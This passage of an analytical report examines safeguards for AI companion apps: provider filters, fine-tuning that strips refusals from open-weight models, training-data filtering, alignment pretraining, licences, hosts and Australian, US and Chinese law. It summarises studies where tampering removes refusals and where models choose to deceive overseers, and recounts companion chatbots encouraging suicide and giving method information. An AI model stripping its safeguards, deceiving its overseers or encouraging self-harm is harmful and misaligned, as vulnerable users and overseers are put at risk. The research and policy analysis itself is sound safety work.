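Open-weight models are also much cheaper, so this evidence doesn't show that filters caused most of the movement. Some customers try hard to stay with a provider that doesn't want them. FoloToy kept advertising OpenAI's models after OpenAI had banned it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, nearly half the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Those customers wanted the best model available, which a companion operator may not need. Chai's blend of three small models retained users better than GPT-3.5 did.

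Stricter safeguards can help more people than they harm even if some operators leave. As an invented example, suppose that all companion apps use hosted models and respond well to 80 percent of users in danger. A provider's stricter safeguards raise this to 95 percent for the apps that stay, but it falls to 50 percent for the apps that leave. If the apps are the same size and have similar users, the change does more good than harm unless over a third of them leave. That threshold would be lower if the apps that leave have the most vulnerable users, which might well be the case. Still, a fairly large share of apps would have to leave for the change to do more harm than good, so one app leaving is not enough to show that it did.

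A safeguard's effect on ordinary conversations also matters. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards just as robust. If that is right, a provider can annoy and lose fewer customers without lowering its standards. A self-harm safeguard can add a helpline number and let the companion keep talking, without refusing anything, and few operators would rebuild their product to avoid that.

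Operators have a much stronger reason to leave a provider over restrictions on sexual content, and when they leave, their users lose the provider's self-harm safeguards. A provider mainly worried about suicide could therefore allow verified operators to generate adult sexual text and keep its strictest controls for self-harm and minors. This would expose the provider to the reputational risks that made OpenAI's investors nervous, and it would work only if the provider could tell adults from children, which OpenAI's age-prediction system often couldn't do.

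Providers could measure the displacement when they introduce a new safeguard gradually, as they often do. They could give a stricter self-harm filter to a random half of their companion customers first, then count how many in each half reduced their traffic over the next three months. The count would miss operators that moved only their riskiest conversations, but a fall in flagged messages without a fall in overall traffic would suggest they had done so.

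## What still reaches an operator that runs its own model

When an operator copies an open-weight model's files and runs the model on its own computers, no other company receives the conversations. The operator therefore avoids the provider's classifiers, account records and reviewers.

The company that developed the model usually doesn't know the app exists. It can publish a classifier alongside the model, but the operator decides whether to run it. The developer also can't recall copies that operators have already downloaded. When Anthropic found weaknesses in how Claude discussed self-harm, it could change the instructions on its own chat service. The developer of an open-weight model can release a better version, but an operator that prefers the old one can keep using it for years.

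The developer has to build any safeguards into the model before publishing it, and they have to survive whatever the operator does to it afterward.

### Trained refusals

Fine-tuning can remove a model's trained refusals. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how well 21 open-weight models resisted tampering, including five that other researchers had trained to resist it. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. They counted an altered model only if it kept at least 90 percent of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. In the worst case, all 21 models scored above 0.74.

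Training models to resist tampering helped little. One method, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's score on the general test from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any tampering. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven methods themselves. On two of their three models, four of the methods changed the average harm score by at most 0.04. Two others badly damaged the Llama models' abilities and still left most of the harm.

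Some methods did better against a much weaker attempt that used little training and mostly harmless data. One of them, once tuned, cut the harm score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07. That result may be relevant to companion apps because an operator can damage a model's safeguards without meaning to. eSafety reports that Character.AI, Chai and Nomi all fine-tuned models on their users' conversations and said they used classifiers or similar tools on this data. Chub AI reported that it checked the training data of only 11 percent of its models for new child abuse material, and of none for self-harm.

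Even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. An ordinary Llama model with eight billion parameters had an average harm score of 0.35 after fine-tuning on such data, compared with 0.85 after deliberate tampering. Hossain and colleagues searched for the settings that did the most damage, so an operator that fine-tunes a model to sound more affectionate would probably unintentionally weaken its refusals less.

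Most of these models had no more than eight billion parameters. Larger models may behave differently, although the two that Hossain and colleagues tried were about as easy to alter. An operator may not need to alter a model at all, since one of these models, Mistral-7B-Instruct, scored 0.64 before it was altered.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals does not add to its knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a developer could keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text after removing biology documents that might help someone make a biological weapon.

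Their filter first searched each document for technical terms from a list. The stricter version removed every document this search flagged, about 8 percent of the main training set and 9 percent of a smaller set used at the end. In a second version, a classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the smaller set and kept those it classified as harmless, so the filter removed only about 5 percent of that set. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

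O'Brien and colleagues then gave the models multiple-choice questions on related biology that isn't itself dangerous. Three other models could answer almost a third of the questions from the four answer choices alone, so the table also gives results for the remaining questions.

| Training data | All questions correct | Questions that are harder to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% |
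| Stricter filter | 39.9% | 34.7% |
| Filter with a second check | 41.2% | 33.9% |

Random guessing would score 25 percent, so the filtered models still had some useful knowledge or some skill at guessing. When they had to judge each answer without seeing the others, they did about as well as chance. Filtering did not appear to reduce their overall performance on unrelated subjects.

The more important test was whether someone could restore the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of text about the subject, for up to 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment to the parameters. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models were still resistant at the end. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid the other safeguard in the same experiment.

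This is impressive compared with the alternatives, but 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the models' original training data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can manage 100 training steps can probably manage thousands. They think finding good training material would be the main obstacle, and note that the research dataset and tests they used, which also covered other subjects, cost over $200,000 to make.

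The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the context, for example by a search tool. Adding a second safeguard largely prevented this, but no combination of safeguards held against both fine-tuning and supplied information. The models were small and had no training as chatbots, so it is unclear how well the results apply to the models operators use now.

### Harm that needs no rare facts

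Eliza needed no specialist knowledge to agree with Pierre or to tell him that he loved her more than he loved his wife. Encouraging a suicidal person, or making a lonely one feel guilty for logging off, takes a way of talking that a model can learn from novels, films and ordinary arguments between couples. A developer could hardly remove all of that from the training data and still have a model that understands people.

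The two obstacles that protect the biology models are also much weaker for companion apps. An operator doesn't need to pay experts for training material, because its users produce conversations every day. Chai had 50 million partial conversations for its scorer in 2023. And if filtering somehow left a model unable to be possessive, the operator could describe a possessive character in the system prompt, much as a search tool can supply missing biology.

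O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the documents, but not for propensities such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. They ran a small test on another research group's 1.7-billion-parameter models. The model trained without toxic and harmful text resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the ordinary one, and it was considerably more likely to give harmful answers when shown examples. They warn against assuming that larger models would behave the same way.

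Other experiments suggest that removing bad text from training data can make a model harder to control. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), researchers added text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts, to a model's training data. The model was more toxic before steering, but the researchers could steer it away from toxicity more successfully than a model trained on less 4chan text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that when developers removed whole documents on a subject, the model later learned to refuse questions about it less reliably. Removing only the relevant tokens avoided this problem and sometimes made the model easier to control than one trained on everything.

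A companion model probably has to be trained on how people express despair in order to respond to it. If a developer removed every discussion of suicide from its training data, the companion might fail to recognize when a user's goodbye is a sign of suicidal intent.

Filtering could still help prevent a model from giving out information about suicide methods, some of which is specialised. Chai's app gave a Vice reporter dangerous information of this kind, which a model can't do if it never learned it. But much of this information is also ordinary safety advice about medicines and household chemicals, which a model needs in order to warn people, so a filter would have to be more selective than one for virology. Nobody seems to have tried this. Even if it worked, the model could still encourage suicide in other ways, such as by telling a user that her family would be better off without her.

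### Building in a better disposition

Developers can try adding good examples instead of removing bad ones. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters. For some of the models, they added documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well, which made up about 1 percent of the training text.

The researchers then gave each model situations in which it had to choose between a good and a bad action, such as whether to deceive the people overseeing it. The ordinary model chose the bad action 45 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained with the extra documents. On a separate set of questions that had no matching documents, the rate fell from 40 to 6 percent, so the model hadn't merely memorised the right answers. Removing most discussion of AI from the training data helped much less,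 lowering the rates to 31 percent on the first set and 22 percent on the second.

Much of the difference remained after further training. Tice and colleagues put all the models through the same chatbot training, which included safety examples, and told them in a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless. The ordinary model then chose the bad action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model with the extra documents. The extra documents lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

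This is the best evidence that a developer can give a model a disposition that lasts beyond the next round of training. But the questions had two fixed answers and concerned AI safety, so the experiment can't show whether a companion model would resist flattering someone over three months. The improvement lasted through harmless fine-tuning, but Tice and colleagues found that it didn't prevent a known problem, where training on narrowly harmful examples makes a model behave badly much more widely. An operator that trains a companion to keep people talking might be doing something similar.

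Researchers also haven't settled when a developer should add such material. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding it in roughly the last tenth of the model's initial training, which would let developers improve models they already have. But *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found an advantage in starting at the beginning or after a fifth of that training. The two studies used different measures. The second also checked how safe its models remained after fine-tuning on mathematics problems, which is a useful test, though mathematics is very different from romance.

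The same method could be tried on companions. A developer could add to a model's training data many stories in which a companion gently disagrees with a friend, encourages her to see other people and takes a mention of suicide seriously. Researchers could then fine-tune the model to maximise conversation length, as an operator might, and measure how much of the improvement remained. If even half did, it would protect people whose messages never reach a provider.

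### Licences

A developer can also attach conditions to the files. Meta's acceptable-use policy for its Llama models prohibits using them to promote or assist self-harm, and Meta can end the licence of a company that breaks the policy. Google's terms for Gemma 3 have similar restrictions and also prohibit content made for sexual gratification. They require anyone who passes on an altered version to pass on the restrictions too. Google also reserves the right to restrict use remotely, although it's hard to see how it could do that to a copy running on someone else's computers.

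Several leading Chinese models have no such rules of conduct. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, and Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0. Both are standard software licences that let anyone use, alter and sell the work, on conditions such as keeping the copyright notice. GPT-J, the model behind Eliza, was also released under Apache 2.0, so EleutherAI would have had no conduct rule to invoke against Chai.

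There seems to be no public case of a developer enforcing a model licence against a companion app. Enforcement would be hard because the developer doesn't receive the conversations and may not be able to tell which model wrote them, especially after other people have fine-tuned the model or merged it with another. An operator that received a legal letter could also switch to a model with a more permissive licence, as easily as it could switch after losing an API account.

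A licence might be more useful after something has gone wrong. If a court case forced an operator to name its model, the developer could no longer say it didn't know the operator was using it, and a broken promise not to facilitate self-harm might count against the operator. But the user isn't a party to the licence, so she would usually have to depend on the developer, such as Meta or Google, to enforce it.

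### Companies that host open models

Running a large model takes expensive computers, so many operators pay to use another company's. If an operator rents the computers and installs the model itself, the company that owns them normally has no reason to look at the conversations. If the operator instead buys replies from a model that the other company has installed, that company can filter messages and cut off customers like any other provider.

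In one documented example, Chai's outside host checked users' messages but not the replies. Chai told eSafety that these checks led to harmful outputs "being blocked at the infrastructure level".

The large cloud companies can filter the models they host. Microsoft has applied filters for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm by default to many of these models, and lets customers adjust them. Amazon has offered similar filters as an option. An optional filter does little to restrain an operator that doesn't want one, but a default filter at least protects users when the operator never thought about filtering. No public comparison seems to show what smaller hosts do.

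Hosts are less able than OpenAI or Anthropic to enforce strict rules, because an operator that dislikes one host's filter can move to another and keep the model, the persona and the chat history. A host that cuts off a companion app may therefore lose the revenue without changing anything for the app's users. A host is less likely to lose customers if it only attaches a warning to a message about suicide and leaves the operator to act on it, since few operators would move to avoid a warning they can ignore.

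Researchers could measure what hosts do fairly simply, by sending the same set of worrying messages to every company that hosts one model. The model's files should be the same everywhere, so if one host consistently blocked messages that the others answered, its filter would be the likely reason. Researchers would have to repeat each message many times, because the same model can vary in quality between hosts.

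### Laws that apply whichever model the operator uses

Laws on companion apps apply to the company that offers the service, so an operator can't avoid them by changing models. It remains responsible for a model that somebody else trained. eSafety points out that such an operator may not know what data went into the model, but can still filter users' messages and the model's replies.

Under the Basic Online Safety Expectations, one of two sets of rules in Australia, online services should take reasonable steps to keep users safe. For generative AI, this includes assessing risks before and after launch and, as far as reasonably practicable, detecting and stopping prompts that would produce harmful material (Gordon and Levitan, 2025, *eSafety Commissioner issues notices to 4 AI companies*).

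The other set, the Online Safety Codes and Standards, is directly enforceable, and the last of the codes on age-restricted material took effect on 9 March 2026. They require age checks on the features most likely to expose children to material such as pornography. They also require moderation, ways to report problems and regular testing. A court can impose a penalty of up to A$49.5 million for each breach. eSafety said in March that it was monitoring and enforcing compliance, but its report announced no penalty against the four companies it had questioned.

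New York and California have rules that also cover adults. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a way to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service, and to remind users during long conversations that they aren't talking to a person. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, also requires a protocol for suicidal users. The operator must publish the protocol on its website and regularly remind users it knows are minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Neither state's law seems to have led to a published ruling against a companion app so far.

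China's rules on humanlike AI services took effect in July 2026. The December 2025 draft went further on suicide than the American laws, since it would have required a person to take over the conversation when a user clearly stated an intention to die. That would be a heavy burden for an app with as few staff as Nomi.

A duty to refer people to a crisis service has a big practical advantage over a provider's usage policy, because anyone can check compliance from outside. A journalist or an official can download the app, write that they want to die and see whether a helpline appears, without knowing which model wrote the reply or which company hosts it. De Standaard did more or less this with Chai in 2023. The check is limited, since an app could pass it and still send a cruel message above the helpline number.

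### What happened in Australia

The Australian rules have been in force long enough to show how operators react. eSafety questioned four companies, and three of them restricted access to their apps in Australia, each in a different way.

Chub AI left Australia. It began blocking users there on 1 October 2025, about two weeks before eSafety sent the formal notices, so the notices can't have been the cause. eSafety connects the decision to its earlier dealings with companies over the Expectations. Chub AI said it had already blocked its explicit companions for Australians from July. But until the full block, people who searched for some companions saw the message "By law, some content is restricted in your country. Please use a VPN". A VPN can make a user appear to be in another country, so the message told people how to avoid the restriction.

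The withdrawal kept an app with no self-harm filter away from Australians who weren't determined to use it. Judging by the regulator's survey, roughly 10,000 Australian children had tried it. Users in other countries still had the same unfiltered models. The block depends on IP addresses, so it doesn't stop people who follow the company's old advice, and the regulator doesn't say how many do. The withdrawal also applied to adults, some of whom presumably lost a companion they were attached to.

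Chai ended free access in Australia on 8 March 2026, the day before the last codes took effect. People can still download the app, but they need a paid subscription to chat. The timing suggests the codes were the reason, although Chai may also have been glad to stop paying for free users' computing.

Charging for a subscription keeps many children out, probably including a good share of the roughly 25,000 who had tried Chai. But a teenager with a bank card or a parent's account can still subscribe, so the charge isn't an age check. During the period eSafety asked about, Chai took no action when it found users below its own minimum age. Requiring a subscription doesn't make the replies any safer either. Chai's separate plan to refuse and redirect messages about self-harm would do more to protect the remaining users, if it works.

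Character.AI introduced age checks for Australians in early 2026 and ended open-ended chat for those under 18. This change affected more children than any other, since about 125,000 had tried the app. Australian law may not have been the main reason, because the company had already announced the same change for its teenage users generally in October 2025, after American families sued it over harm to their children.

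The change removed the largest source of companion chat for Australian teenagers, which was also the version with the most safeguards. Character.AI's service for minors had stricter filters, fewer characters, tools for parents and a notification after an hour of use. A fifteen-year-old who gets past the age check now uses the adult version, which filters less. Whether the change made teenagers safer overall depends on how well the age checks work, and the company hasn't published results for them.

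Nomi stayed and also added age checks. After the reporting period, it gave every companion a permanent hidden instruction to reject child abuse and the encouragement of self-harm. This is perhaps the most interesting change for an operator that runs its own model, because it costs almost nothing and applies to every conversation. But it works only if the model still follows the instruction after a user has spent months steering the persona away from it, and nobody outside the company has tested that.

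The public figures don't show where the displaced users went. eSafety surveyed children once, in 2026, and mostly asked whether they had ever used a service, so the results can't show moves from one app to another. The notices were also one-off. According to eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices*, the regulator can instead require regular reports, which could show whether other companies' user numbers rose after Chub AI left.

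The survey suggests that general AI assistants are one likely destination. Only 8 percent of the children had ever used a companion app, but 79 percent had used either a companion or a general AI assistant. Just over half of that group had used one for what the regulator calls companion-type purposes, such as talking about their feelings or asking for advice. That is over a million children, compared with about 200,000 who had used a companion app. Many teenagers who lost access to Character.AI probably already had an assistant such as ChatGPT on their phones. Any who confided in it instead were again protected by a provider's own filters, but any who moved to a smaller companion app that runs its own model and doesn't check ages had less protection than before.
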